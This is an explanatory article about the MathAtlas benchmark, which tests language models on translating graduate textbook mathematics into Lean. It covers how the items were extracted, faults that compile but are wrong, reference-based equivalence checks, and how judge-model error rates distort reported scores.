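# MathAtlas: the finding that language models fail over 90% of graduate-level mathematics formalization

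## What was reported, and what formalization means

MathAtlas is a benchmark that measures how well language models translate graduate-level mathematics from textbook prose into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check it. Patel and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz released it on May 13, 2026, with about 52,000 items from 103 textbooks. The best system they tested on theorem statements, a specialized model called ReForm 8B, got 9.8% of them right. The claim that language models fail over 90% of graduate-level formalization tasks comes from this result. OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b had the best score on definitions, 16.7%. It also had the best score on MA-Hard, 2.6%. MA-Hard consists of about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier concepts.

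The paper is a preprint that lists no conference or journal. It appeared a week after the May 6 paper deadline for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference that had scheduled its decisions for September 24. The timing would fit a submission to NeurIPS, but it does not confirm that the paper was submitted or accepted there.

MathAtlas counted a translation as correct only if Lean accepted it as well-formed code and a language model judged that it meant the same as the textbook passage. Lean alone cannot determine whether the meanings match.

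### What Lean checks

In Lean every object has a type. The number 1 can be a natural number or a real number, and the squaring function can run from the reals to the reals or from the naturals to the naturals. Textbooks leave the reader to infer the intended types from context, so translating a textbook statement into Lean requires choosing them.

Lean checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a mathematician, a search program or a language model. Its kernel, a small program inside Lean, goes through the proof step by step and rejects any step that the rules of the logic do not allow. But the check is relative to the axioms and assumptions behind the proof, as Lee (2026) notes in *(auto)formalization, but why*.

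Almost everyone who formalizes mathematics in Lean builds on existing work. Mathlib, the main shared library, contains about 2.1 million lines of definitions and proved theorems, the product of years of expert work. For example, stating a theorem about compact metric spaces requires definitions of metrics, topology and compactness, which a file can import from Mathlib. Mathlib covers algebra well but has large gaps in differential geometry. When it lacks a concept, the writer has to formalize that concept first.

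Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a tutorial of November 2026 for working mathematicians, begin with a familiar inequality. For any two nonnegative real numbers, the square root of their product is at most their average. (For 2 and 8, the root is 4 and the average is 5.) With different letters and a different name, their Lean version looks like this:

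```lean
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The word `theorem` starts a theorem, and the theorem's name, `mean_ineq`, has no effect on its meaning. Next, `(x y : ℝ)` introduces two real numbers. The colon means "of type", and ℝ is the type of the reals. Then `(hx : 0 ≤ x)` is the hypothesis that x is at least zero, and `hx` is a label the proof can use to refer to it. Likewise, `(hy : 0 ≤ y)` is the hypothesis that y is at least zero. The colon at the end of the line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, which fills the second line up to the `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, and `by` introduces a list of proof instructions. Here the list has one entry, `sorry`.

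The word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The actual proof is short. The square of √x − √y cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives x + y − 2√(xy) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the claim. A test of translation doesn't require a proof, so the model writes the claim and ends it with `sorry`. Lean can still check that every symbol exists and that the types fit together.

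Now change one symbol, in two places if one counts the comment a careful author would add:

```lean
-- here x and y range over ℕ
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℕ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

Lean ignores the comment, which is the text after the two dashes, and compiles the rest without errors. The conclusion is identical, but ℕ is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the theorem now covers 2 and 8 but leaves out ½ and π. This theorem is true and provable, and the kernel will accept the proof, but it is not the theorem in the book.

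Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, list a changed domain and a missing hypothesis among the faults that compilation does not catch. Without `hx` and `hy`, the original statement would also cover x = y = −1, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. Lean would compile this false claim as long as `sorry` stood in for the proof. Zhang and colleagues also warn of vacuous claims. Suppose a translator kept the hypothesis 0 ≤ x and added x < 0. No number satisfies both, so one could prove any conclusion from them, such as √(xy) < −5.

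The kernel guarantees that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses, but someone still has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one. Liehr and colleagues practiced this with a game. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one copied from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and tried to identify the one with the error.

### Stating, defining and proving

People use the word "formalization" for three different tasks, and a score on one of them is no guide to the others.

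Statement formalization, the task in the example above, means writing a theorem's claim in Lean without its proof. The 9.8% figure is for this task.

Formalizing a definition has its own difficulties. Lee's example is the group, a basic structure in algebra. A textbook usually requires an associative operation, an identity element, and for each element an inverse that works on both sides. Mathlib's definition requires only an inverse on the left, because one can prove that the same element also works on the right. Both versions define the same thing, but a grader who compared them line by line would wrongly conclude that they don't match. A mistaken definition is also harder to notice than a mistaken theorem, because attempts to prove a false theorem will fail, whereas a definition needs no proof. Every theorem built on the definition then inherits the mistake.

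Zhang, Valentino and Freitas had already studied definitions separately in *Autoformalization in the Wild* (2025), using examples from Wikipedia and research papers. Patel and colleagues found that models trained specifically to translate theorems could not transfer that skill to definitions, so the MathAtlas scores for definitions come only from general-purpose models.

In proof completion, the system is given a formal statement and must prove it. Most provers built on language models work this way and need an expert to write the statement, as *Mathesis* (2026) notes. A recent example is *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), a set of 341 problems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited each statement. The system receives the statement and an ordinary-language proof, and must turn that proof into Lean, building any definitions and intermediate results that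 Mathlib lacks.

Proof completion is graded differently from the other tasks. Once experts have fixed the statement, the kernel can check whether a proof is valid without anyone having to judge meaning. No equivalent check exists for statements and definitions.

A system that starts from ordinary language has to translate a problem into a formal statement and then prove it, so a poor translation can make the system fail even if its prover is good. *Mathesis* pairs a new statement translator with existing provers and includes a test of 495 proof problems from college entrance exams. With the same prover, replacing an older translator, Herald, with the new one raised the share of these problems the system solved from 11% to 25%.

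MathAtlas includes textbook proofs, but Patel and colleagues scored only statements and definitions and left the proofs for later. No model in their experiments had to prove a theorem.

### Why formalize at all

The oldest motive for formalizing a proof is doubt about whether it is right. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on computer calculations that reviewers could not easily verify by hand. Hales and a large group of collaborators spent about ten years formalizing it in the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his own proofs for a similar reason. That project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in July 2022.

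Lee, who recounts both cases, adds that a formal proof is easy to modify. One can change a constant in the theorem, and Lean will show which step fails, if any. Terence Tao and collaborators had formalized a theorem in additive combinatorics with a bound of 2K¹². Another mathematician later lowered the exponent to 11, mainly by changing a constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8, and updating the formal version seems to have been fairly easy.

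The obstacle to formalization was always the labor it required. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, recalls that in 2024 Kevin Buzzard had just won about £934,000 for five years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He planned only to trace the proof back to what mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, not to formalize everything behind it. Language models wrote mathematics quickly but made many errors. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean, was appealing because it would combine the speed of the model with the strictness of the kernel. By September 2026, according to Asher, an AI system had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. At Meta, Rammal, Patel (a different Patel) and colleagues hope to see automatic checking of research mathematics by humans and machines alike.

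In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics and think it could greatly widen mathematical discovery. But they expect that a hasty effort would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

### The tests that came before

In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that a language model could translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle/HOL. They called the result surprising, since the goal had long seemed out of reach. The lower figure of 9.8% doesn't show that models have become worse, because the 2022 problems were far easier and the formal language and grading were different.

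Competition problems remained the usual material for some time. miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, consists of olympiad-level problems. *ProofNet*, by Azerbayev, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), covered university mathematics with 371 examples, mostly from popular undergraduate textbooks. Each example has a statement and proof in ordinary language and a formal statement in Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean. Competition and textbook problems tend to suit a translation test because they use standard concepts and usually fit in a few lines.

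Harder benchmarks existed, but they were small. FATE-H and FATE-X, both from 2025, each contained 100 problems from abstract and commutative algebra. Graduate textbooks differ from such problem sets because their theorems depend on definitions from many pages earlier, their notation carries over between sections, and some of their concepts have no counterpart in Mathlib. Patel and colleagues took their items unchanged from these textbooks.

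## How the tasks were taken from 103 textbooks

Patel and colleagues built MathAtlas almost entirely with software. They ran PDFs of the textbooks through a series of programs that extracted the theorems, definitions and other items, and had people check samples of the result. The language model gpt-oss-120b did most of the extraction and was later one of the models they tested.

### From page to entity

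The first program, Nougat, is a neural network that converts academic PDFs into text, with the formulas in markup. Patel and colleagues discarded pages such as indexes and glossaries and gave the rest to gpt-oss-120b. The model had to find every theorem, definition, exercise, example and proof and copy it word for word, along with any label, such as "Theorem 15". Each of these passages is called an entity. Lemmas, propositions and corollaries count as theorems.

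Many textbook definitions have no heading or number and may appear in the middle of a paragraph. Patel and colleagues therefore gave the model a list of phrases that signal a definition, such as "we call" and "is said to be", and told it that leaving out an unlabeled definition was an error. A paragraph that introduces several terms stays as one entity. For example, Definition 2.7.10 in one of the books defines both "invariant" and "adjoint invariant" bilinear forms, so a correct translation may need two Lean definitions. In a separate pass, gpt-oss-120b listed the names of the concepts each definition introduces.

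The extraction produced 52,052 entities from 87 fields and subfields of mathematics, including real analysis, category theory and quantum groups. To estimate how often it made errors, annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in mathematics checked 250 entities, 50 of each type. They counted an entity as valid if it was complete and had the right type.

| Type | Approximate number in MathAtlas | Valid in a sample of 50 |
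|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 18,000 | 94% |
| Exercises | 10,000 | 94% |
| Definitions | 10,000 | 98% |
| Proofs | 10,000 | 80% |
| Examples | 5,000 | 86% |

Overall, 90.4% of the sample was valid. Proofs had the lowest valid share, but the published scores exclude them. Patel and colleagues scored theorems, exercises and examples as one group of about 33,000 statements. About 93% of that group should be valid when each type is weighted by its size, though samples of 50 allow only a rough estimate. Damaged or mislabeled text can therefore explain only a small part of the failures on statements. The check covered only what the model extracted, so it doesn't measure how many theorems and definitions the model missed.

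### References and links

To record what earlier material each entity relies on, Patel and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b mark three kinds of reference.

An object reference is the name of a mathematical concept that the entity uses but does not define. The paper's example is Proposition 15, a theorem about Dedekind rings, in which ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals, much as whole numbers factor into primes. The proposition has object references to "Dedekind ring", "prime ideals" and "principal ideal ring", which is a ring where every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. Stating the proposition in Lean requires formal versions of all three concepts. Their definitions contain object references too, and so on down to the most basic concepts.

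An entity reference points to a particular item in the book, such as "Theorem 2.1" or "the previous lemma".

A local variable reference is a symbol that the entity uses without introducing it. A passage that begins "Let G be a group" introduces G. The sentence "M is compact iff G is abelian" introduces neither M nor G, so on its own it has two local variable references.

About 90% of entities contain at least one object reference, and 20.5% contain at least one entity reference. There are roughly 193,000 object references in total, an average of 3.69 per entity, and about 17,000 entity references.

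The next program linked these references to the entities they point to. For each reference, it searched a database of all the entities for passages with a similar meaning, and gpt-oss-120b chose a match or decided that none fit. If several fit, the program gave priority to one from the same textbook. It found a target for 83.7% of object references and more than 99.8% of entity references, producing about 178,000 relations in all. For example, a relation might link the definition of a metric space to the definition of a topological space. For the remaining 16.3% of object references, either the extracted passages contain no definition of the concept or the search failed to find it.

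Annotators checked 50 object references and 50 entity references. The model had extracted 96 of the 100 correctly. In three of the four errors, it had treated an entity's own label as a reference to another entity.

They also checked the links, and Patel and colleagues summarize the result as an F1 score of 94.8%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the links made that were right, here 91%. Recall is the share of the links that should exist that the program actually made, here 99%. The formula is

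F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 2 × 0.91 × 0.99 / 1.90 = 0.948. Unlike an ordinary average, F1 is low whenever either measure is low. A program with 100% recall and 10% precision would average 55%, but its F1 would be 18%.

The recall figure is probably too high. Annotators looked for the right target among ten candidates returned by a search. If none fit, they assumed no target existed, so a target the search overlooked did not count as a miss.

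Finally, Patel and colleagues matched the definitions to Mathlib. They entered the text of each definition into LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, and gpt-oss-120b picked the best of ten results or rejected them all. Sometimes the results included only theorems that used a concept, not its definition. The model could then infer the formal name from repeated use, as with `CharZero`, Mathlib's name for characteristic zero, but it could not propose a name that was missing from the results. Patel and colleagues later used these matches to compare concepts that Mathlib contains with concepts it lacks.

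### Items that cannot be solved from their own text

An entity can meet the annotators' definition of valid even if it can't be understood on its own. For instance, the full text of Example 5.1.14 in a differential equations textbook is "Find two fundamental matrices for the linear homogeneous system in Example 5.1.11." The columns of a fundamental matrix are independent solutions of a system of linear differential equations, and the equations for this system are in Example 5.1.11.

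In the main experiments, Patel and colleagues gave each model only the text of the entity, so for Example 5.1.14 the model had no equations. It could invent a system and write valid Lean about it, but that would formalize a different problem from the one in the book. Even with the equations, the model would have to do more than translate. A Lean theorem has to contain a claim, so the model would first have to find the two matrices and then state that they are fundamental.

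Patel and colleagues print Example 5.1.14 with two other sample entities, which also depend on text outside themselves. The formula in Definition 2.7.10 contains a factor p(v, X) with no explanation of p, and Corollary 3.A.24, about compact Kähler manifolds, contains an unexplained superscript c. A specialist could probably guess both meanings, and a language model that has read similar books might too, but neither could confirm the guess from the entity alone.

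It is hard to say how many of the 52,052 items have this problem. The 20.5% that cite another entity give only a rough estimate. That figure could be too high because it includes proofs, which often cite earlier results and which nobody scored, and because some citations are harmless, as when an exercise mentions a theorem only as a hint. It could also be too low because an entity with no citation can still use an undefined symbol or rely on a convention from the start of the chapter. Patel and colleagues report no count of local variable references.

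*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses MA-Align, a set of 200 MathAtlas entities with Lean translations that Patel and colleagues had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. Feng and colleagues added the context a reader would need from the textbooks, then removed it again from 58 of the items. For 23 of these, their annotators found that nobody could tell whether the Lean version was right, because it matched one reasonable reading of the text but not another. Neither of MA-Align's two labels fits these 23 items. Feng and colleagues had deliberately looked for such cases, so the proportion is not an estimate for MathAtlas as a whole.

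The missing context was usually short. Across the 122 MA-Align items that Feng and colleagues annotated with full context, the context had a median length of 163 characters of source text, compared with 195.5 for the item itself. The longest context was 1,829 characters.

The context needed to formalize a statement can be short but far from it in the book. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how textbooks may state an assumption once and rely on it many pages later. Agents that worked from nearby text often missed such assumptions, and the error was discovered only when someone later tried to prove the theorem. MathAtlas records some of the missing context, since each entity comes with its links and some surrounding text. A system could use the link from Example 5.1.14 to look up the equations. The models in the main experiments did not have the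 links, and giving some of them the few hundred tokens before the entity did not improve their best scores.

In *CAM-Bench*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled in missing context before testing any model. They started from 1,550 textbook exercises in optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. Their software looked up each definition, equation or theorem that an exercise cited, then whatever those passages cited, and rewrote the exercise as a self-contained statement. A language model compared each new version with the original. It initially accepted only 410 exercises, marked 211 for revision and held back 929. Of those held back, 351 still lacked something they depended on, and another 512 were unsuitable for Lean as written, for example because they required plotting or describing something. Long and colleagues kept the 841 exercises (54%) that were usable after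 repairs.

MathAtlas had no such filter. Exercises and examples make up almost half of its statements, and some of them must be impossible to translate from their own text. The proportions may differ from those in *CAM-Bench*, because exercises in applied mathematics probably involve more plotting and computing than exercises in a subject like algebra. Theorems are less likely to have this problem, since they already state a claim.

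If a fifth of the statements were impossible and models got all of them wrong, the best score of 9.8% would correspond to about 12% on the statements that can be solved. If half were impossible, it would be about 20%. Both scores are still low, but if even slightly more than 2% of the statements were impossible, the best system's failure rate on the rest would no longer be "over 90%".

### Size and curation

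Long and colleagues' final set has 778 exercises. MathAtlas is more than 60 times as large, partly because nobody had to repair its items or write correct Lean versions of them.

Benchmarks with expert-written answers have mostly been small. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, describes two that draw on the standard algebra textbook by Dummit and Foote. For ProofNet, experts formalized 87 problems from that book by hand. FATE-M has 141 problems from 12 textbooks, with Lean versions written by students and checked by reviewers with PhD-level training. In work by Feng and colleagues, four experts needed about eight person-months to annotate 460 pairs of textbook passages and Lean statements. At that pace, 52,052 items would take about 75 person-years. Writing the Lean versions from scratch is a different task, but it is unlikely to be much faster.

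A benchmark can be large and have reference answers if it starts from mathematics that people have already formalized. *AIProver* (2026) introduces LoCoBench, which has 58,900 theorems with proofs. All but 71 come from existing formal libraries, including Mathlib and the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. But such a benchmark contains little mathematics that is new to formalization. MathAtlas also includes concepts that Mathlib lacks, and anyone translating new mathematics has to handle such concepts.

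MathAtlas has no reference answers, which affects the items as well as the grading. An expert writing a Lean version of Example 5.1.14 would have noticed at once that the equations were missing. Without that step, nobody has confirmed that every statement can be translated correctly from the text provided. Patel and colleagues also report no human score, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful expert would come under the same conditions.

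Reference answers can be wrong too, sometimes because of missing context. Feng and colleagues give an example from Axler's textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which uses the letter F for either the real or the complex numbers. The book explains this convention well before the relevant exercise. ProofNet's expert-written answer covered only the complex numbers, and the mistake remained until ProofNet-Verified corrected it.

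### The open split

About 30% of the entities come from Springer textbooks, and copyright law prevented Patel and colleagues from publishing them. They released the other 70%, roughly 36,000 entities, as an open split. They also provide code that people with access to the Springer books can run to get the full benchmark. They left out some other textbooks because of copyright concerns, which they note could bias the data.

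All of MA-Hard is in the open split, so anyone can repeat the hardest test without buying a book. Using only the open split also seems to make little difference to the main result. ReForm 8B got 9.2% of the statements right on the open split, compared with 9.8% on the full set.

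## How a formalization is judged correct

Patel and colleagues report three figures for each system. The compile rate is the share of its outputs that Lean accepts as well-formed code. Faithfulness is the share of compiling outputs that a judge model accepted as having the same mathematical meaning as the textbook passage. Correctness is the share of all outputs that pass both tests, so it is the product of the other two figures. For example, 28.5% of gpt-oss-120b's definitions compiled and the judge accepted 58.5% of those, which makes 16.7% correct. For ReForm 8B's statements, multiplying 19.0% by 48.4% gives 9.2%, slightly below the reported 9.8%.

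The compile check is exact, but its result depends on the version of Lean and Mathlib. Patel and colleagues used Lean 4.24.0. Mathlib's maintainers regularly rename and reorganize its contents, so a statement can fail to compile just because the model learned an old name. *Lean-GAP* attributes many of a coding agent's remaining failures to such changes.

### Code that compiles and is wrong

One of the university textbooks that Zhang and colleagues used states that if a nonempty set G of real n×n matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. For any A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, and so is their product, which is the identity. An agent translated the claim into Lean with one hypothesis for products and one for inverses, and the code compiled.

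The Lean version is false. Mathlib defines an inverse for every square matrix, and uses the zero matrix when the matrix is not invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies both hypotheses but does not contain the identity. The agent had dropped the textbook's unstated hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible. Three human reviewers gave the translation scores of 10, 5 and 2.

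Another of their examples comes from a first graduate course in complex analysis. An analytic function g has a logarithm on a region exactly when it is never zero there and it maps every closed loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition required only that, for every loop in the region, there is some loop that can shrink in this way, and it did not mention the image of the original loop. A loop that stays at one point always meets this condition, so the Lean theorem implied that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. The function g(z) = z on the plane without zero is a counterexample.

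Definitions can be empty in a more obvious way. Among the faults that *Lean-GAP* catalogs is a central concept defined as `True`. Applied to the Dedekind rings of Proposition 15, it would look like this:

```lean
def MyDedekindRing (R : Type) : Prop := True
```

Lean accepts a definition of "Dedekind ring" that every R satisfies. Under such a definition, a theorem that concludes "R is a Dedekind ring" is trivially true, and one that begins "Let R be a Dedekind ring" applies to every R and is probably false. GPT-5 wrote definitions of this kind 14 times when it translated the exercises in Dummit and Foote's algebra textbook.

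A translation can also replace a concept with a weaker one. An exercise in the same book is to show that, for a discrete valuation ring R with its single maximal ideal M, each quotient Mⁿ/Mⁿ⁺¹ is a one-dimensional vector space over the field R/M. In such a ring, every nonzero ideal is a power of M. OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a file that compiled but left out the defining property of a discrete valuation ring. The claim is false without that property. For example, the ring of power series in two variables also has a single maximal ideal, but M/M² has dimension two. Mathlib already contained everything needed to state the exercise correctly.

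Simple text searches find few of these errors. *Lean-GAP* lists eleven suspicious patterns, such as a conclusion that reads `True`. Searching for them flagged 1.9% of GPT-5's declarations, although a judge model rated fewer than half of GPT-5's files as fully faithful.

### Expert reading

According to *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), the most reliable test is to have someone who knows the mathematics, Lean and Mathlib read both the original statement and its formalization. It is also slow. The project behind *Lean-GAP* aims to formalize all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote and had finished 430 when the paper appeared. Software did most of the work of converting the scanned pages and drafting the Lean code, but checking the meaning took the most time. One contributor rewrites each exercise as a self-contained claim and checks the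 Lean version against it, and then a second mathematician reviews both.

When Codex could see Lean's error messages and try again, it produced compiling code for 95.5% of the exercises, but a judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, rated only 51.2% of its files as faithful and another 38.4% as partly faithful. Nobody had calibrated this judge against experts, so *Lean-GAP* uses its ratings only to compare models.

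Experts make mistakes too. One exercise states that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The first handwritten Lean version kept the inverses in the original order, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught the error.

Sometimes the mistake is in the book, as in another exercise, one part of which claims that for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² is not congruent to 1 modulo pⁿ. For n = 1, the exponent pⁿ⁻² is not a whole number. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 2 is 0 and the exponent becomes p⁰ = 1. With p = 3, the claim becomes that 4 is not congruent to 1 modulo 3, which is false. Aristotle, an automated prover, found this counterexample, and the reviewers added the hypothesis n ≥ 2. The original translation followed the book's wording closely, so whether it was faithful depends on whether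 a grader compares it with the wording or with the intended claim.

Such cases help explain why experts disagree. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers judge a random sample of 59 outputs, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. In a separate check of rejected outputs, Lean confirmed errors in two that most of the reviewers had considered faithful, including one that omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b. A judge model that agrees with human labels 80% of the time may therefore be closer to human performance than that figure suggests.

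### Comparison with a reference

If an expert has already written a correct Lean version, a program can compare a new translation with it, usually by checking whether each statement implies the other.

Poiroux and colleagues built such a test, BEq+. It treats the reference as already proved in a Lean file and tries to derive the new translation from it with a fixed list of proof methods. Then it tries to derive the reference from the translation in the same way. The translation passes only if both attempts succeed. An earlier test, BEq, relied partly on a language model to find these proofs, but BEq+ uses no model and runs on an ordinary processor.

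To measure how well this works, Poiroux and colleagues released ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 translations of undergraduate exercises. Each has a reference and a human label, and 1,142 are labeled correct. BEq+ had 98.0% precision but only 48.3% recall, because it found no proof for more than half of the correct translations.

BEq+ therefore gives scores that are too low. In one experiment, human graders accepted 45.1% of GPT-4o's translations, while BEq+ accepted 23.4%. But it ranks systems well. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.974, compared with 0.655 for the compile rate.

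Mutual implication also has a logical weakness, because it makes any two theorems equivalent. A good enough prover can prove each one from scratch, without using the other, and so "derive" each from the other. This applies to the inequality between the square root of a product and the average, since the correct version for real numbers and the mistaken version for natural numbers are both true. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational".

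BEq+ limits this problem by restricting the proof methods. Li and colleagues instead specify which steps may be used to turn one statement into the other, such as reordering its parts or rewriting it with an equation from Mathlib. A program then checks that the finished proof uses only these kinds of steps. They tested this on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, after reviewing the labels and changing 102 from equivalent to non-equivalent.

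| Test, on the revised labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq's search | 100% | 65.6% |

When a strong language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, was asked to write the proofs, it proved both directions for more than 40% of 104 non-equivalent pairs under two of the four prompts tried. Lean accepted those proofs because they were valid, but SemantEq's inspection accepted none of the pairs. With the best prompt, the inspection accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. So as provers improve, a test that requires only valid proofs will accept more wrong translations.

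All these methods depend on the reference. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 references (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, and a translation that repeats such a mistake will pass. They also can't be used without a reference, as *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) points out. MathAtlas has no references, so Patel and colleagues needed a judge that could compare Lean code directly with the textbook.

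### CriticLean and MA-Align

*MathAtlas* uses CriticLean 32B, a language model trained to decide whether a Lean translation matches the original passage. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the model by reinforcement learning on 4,000 expert-labeled examples, half of them correct and half incorrect, and rewarded it when its judgment matched the label.

Their own test set, CriticLeanBench, has 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations, mostly of problems from olympiad to undergraduate level. The 32B model judged 87.0% of the translations correctly, accepting 88.4% of the correct ones and rejecting 85.6% of the incorrect ones. Fifty of the incorrect translations did not compile, an error the judge never has to detect in MathAtlas.

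Patel and colleagues tested how well judges work on graduate mathematics using MA-Align, their set of 200 translations labeled faithful or unfaithful. gpt-oss-120b wrote all the translations, and all of them compiled. Patel and colleagues chose the items to balance the two labels more evenly than a random sample would. On a balanced set, a judge that guessed at random would be right about half the time.

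The table shows how often three judges agreed with the human labels. ConsistencyCheck is another test set of easier mathematics.

| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | CriticLeanBench | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 32B | 82.6% | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| gpt-5.2 | 82.1% | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.1% | 83.8% | 78% | 65% |

CriticLean's agreement on statements was more than 11 points lower on MA-Align than on CriticLeanBench. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 did better, but its prompt included examples from MathAtlas, which probably helped. Patel and colleagues still chose CriticLean for the main experiments because gpt-5.2 is proprietary and expensive, while anyone can download and run CriticLean.

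Newer models also have trouble with this task. Feng and colleagues asked eight models to mark each place where a Lean version departs from its source. The best, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items. Finding every defect is harder than giving a verdict, since one defect is enough to reject a translation. When Feng and colleagues removed the context needed to judge some items, GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of those items as impossible to judge.

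Judges seem to do best when the Lean version follows the source closely. *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (Gießing, Satpute and colleagues, 2026) studied links between Mathlib and the Stacks Project, a large online textbook of algebraic geometry. Mathlib's contributors had tagged 482 links by hand. A search engine looked for more candidates, and a judge model sorted them. Of the 108 matches in previously unlinked sections that the judge labeled exact, 103 were right.

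The judge's other verdicts were less reliable. When it called the top search result for a hand-tagged passage a generalization of the textbook statement, the contributors had tagged the same result only 58% of the time, compared with 64% when it called the result equivalent. This is partly because people have no fixed rule either. One lemma in the Stacks Project is about an algebraic closure, and Mathlib's version covers any normal extension, a broader class of fields. The contributors accepted the broader theorem as a formalization, but a strict reader could object that it states something else. Gießing and colleagues conclude that both kinds of verdict need human oversight.

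### What judge errors do to a score

A judge can reject a faithful translation or accept an unfaithful one. Sensitivity is the share of faithful translations that it accepts, and specificity is the share of unfaithful translations that it rejects. Suppose that a share t of a system's compiling outputs is truly faithful. The share p that passes the judge is then

p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

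The first term is the faithful outputs that pass, and the second is the unfaithful outputs that pass by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relation to judge models. Solving for t gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for correcting scores:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

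CriticLean agreed with people on 75% of MA-Align statements. The simplest guess is that its sensitivity and specificity were both 75%. The pass rate would then be p = 0.25 + 0.5t, where t is the true share of faithful outputs. Even a system with no faithful outputs would have a pass rate of 25%, because CriticLean would wrongly accept a quarter of them.

Yet only 8.4% of the compiling statements from Kimina 7B, a specialized model, passed. Putting 8.4% into the formula gives t = −33%, which is impossible. Two other systems, Herald and ATLAS, also had pass rates below 25%. So the judge's specificity on these outputs must have exceeded 75%. If the judge accepts faithful outputs at least as often as unfaithful ones, it must have rejected at least 91.6% of Kimina's unfaithful statements.

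MA-Align contains only translations by gpt-oss-120b, so it does not establish how the judge behaved on other systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several systems assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that many errors by one-shot translators, including a Kimina model, were obvious, such as claims that are true regardless of the mathematics. A judge could reject nearly all of those and still miss subtler errors by a better translator.

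The balance between the two kinds of error matters a great deal. If the MA-Align labels for statements are evenly balanced, an accuracy of 75% means that sensitivity and specificity average 75%. Here are three combinations that fit, applied to ReForm 8B, whose compile rate was 19.0% and whose pass rate was 48.4%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Truly faithful share of compiling outputs | True correctness |
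|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 17% | 3.2% |
| 75% | 75% | 47% | 8.9% |
| 58.4% | 91.6% | 80% | 15.2% |

The judge's errors could therefore have made ReForm 8B's score up to three times too high, or noticeably too low. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show which happened. Finding out would require separate counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected translations, ideally for each system.

Even with that table, the correction would be rough. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 in all three rows, so any error in the numerator doubles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small. MA-Align also has only 200 items. If about half of them are statements, chance alone could move the 75% by about eight points in either direction.

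The judge's verdict matters only for outputs that compile, so even if the judge makes errors, a model's true correctness rate cannot exceed its compile rate. For ReForm 8B, the compile rate is 19.0%.

Judge errors matter more as translators improve. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a judge accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of a system's compiling outputs are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are justified, but if only 1% are wrong, 8% are justified, because correct outputs then far outnumber wrong ones.

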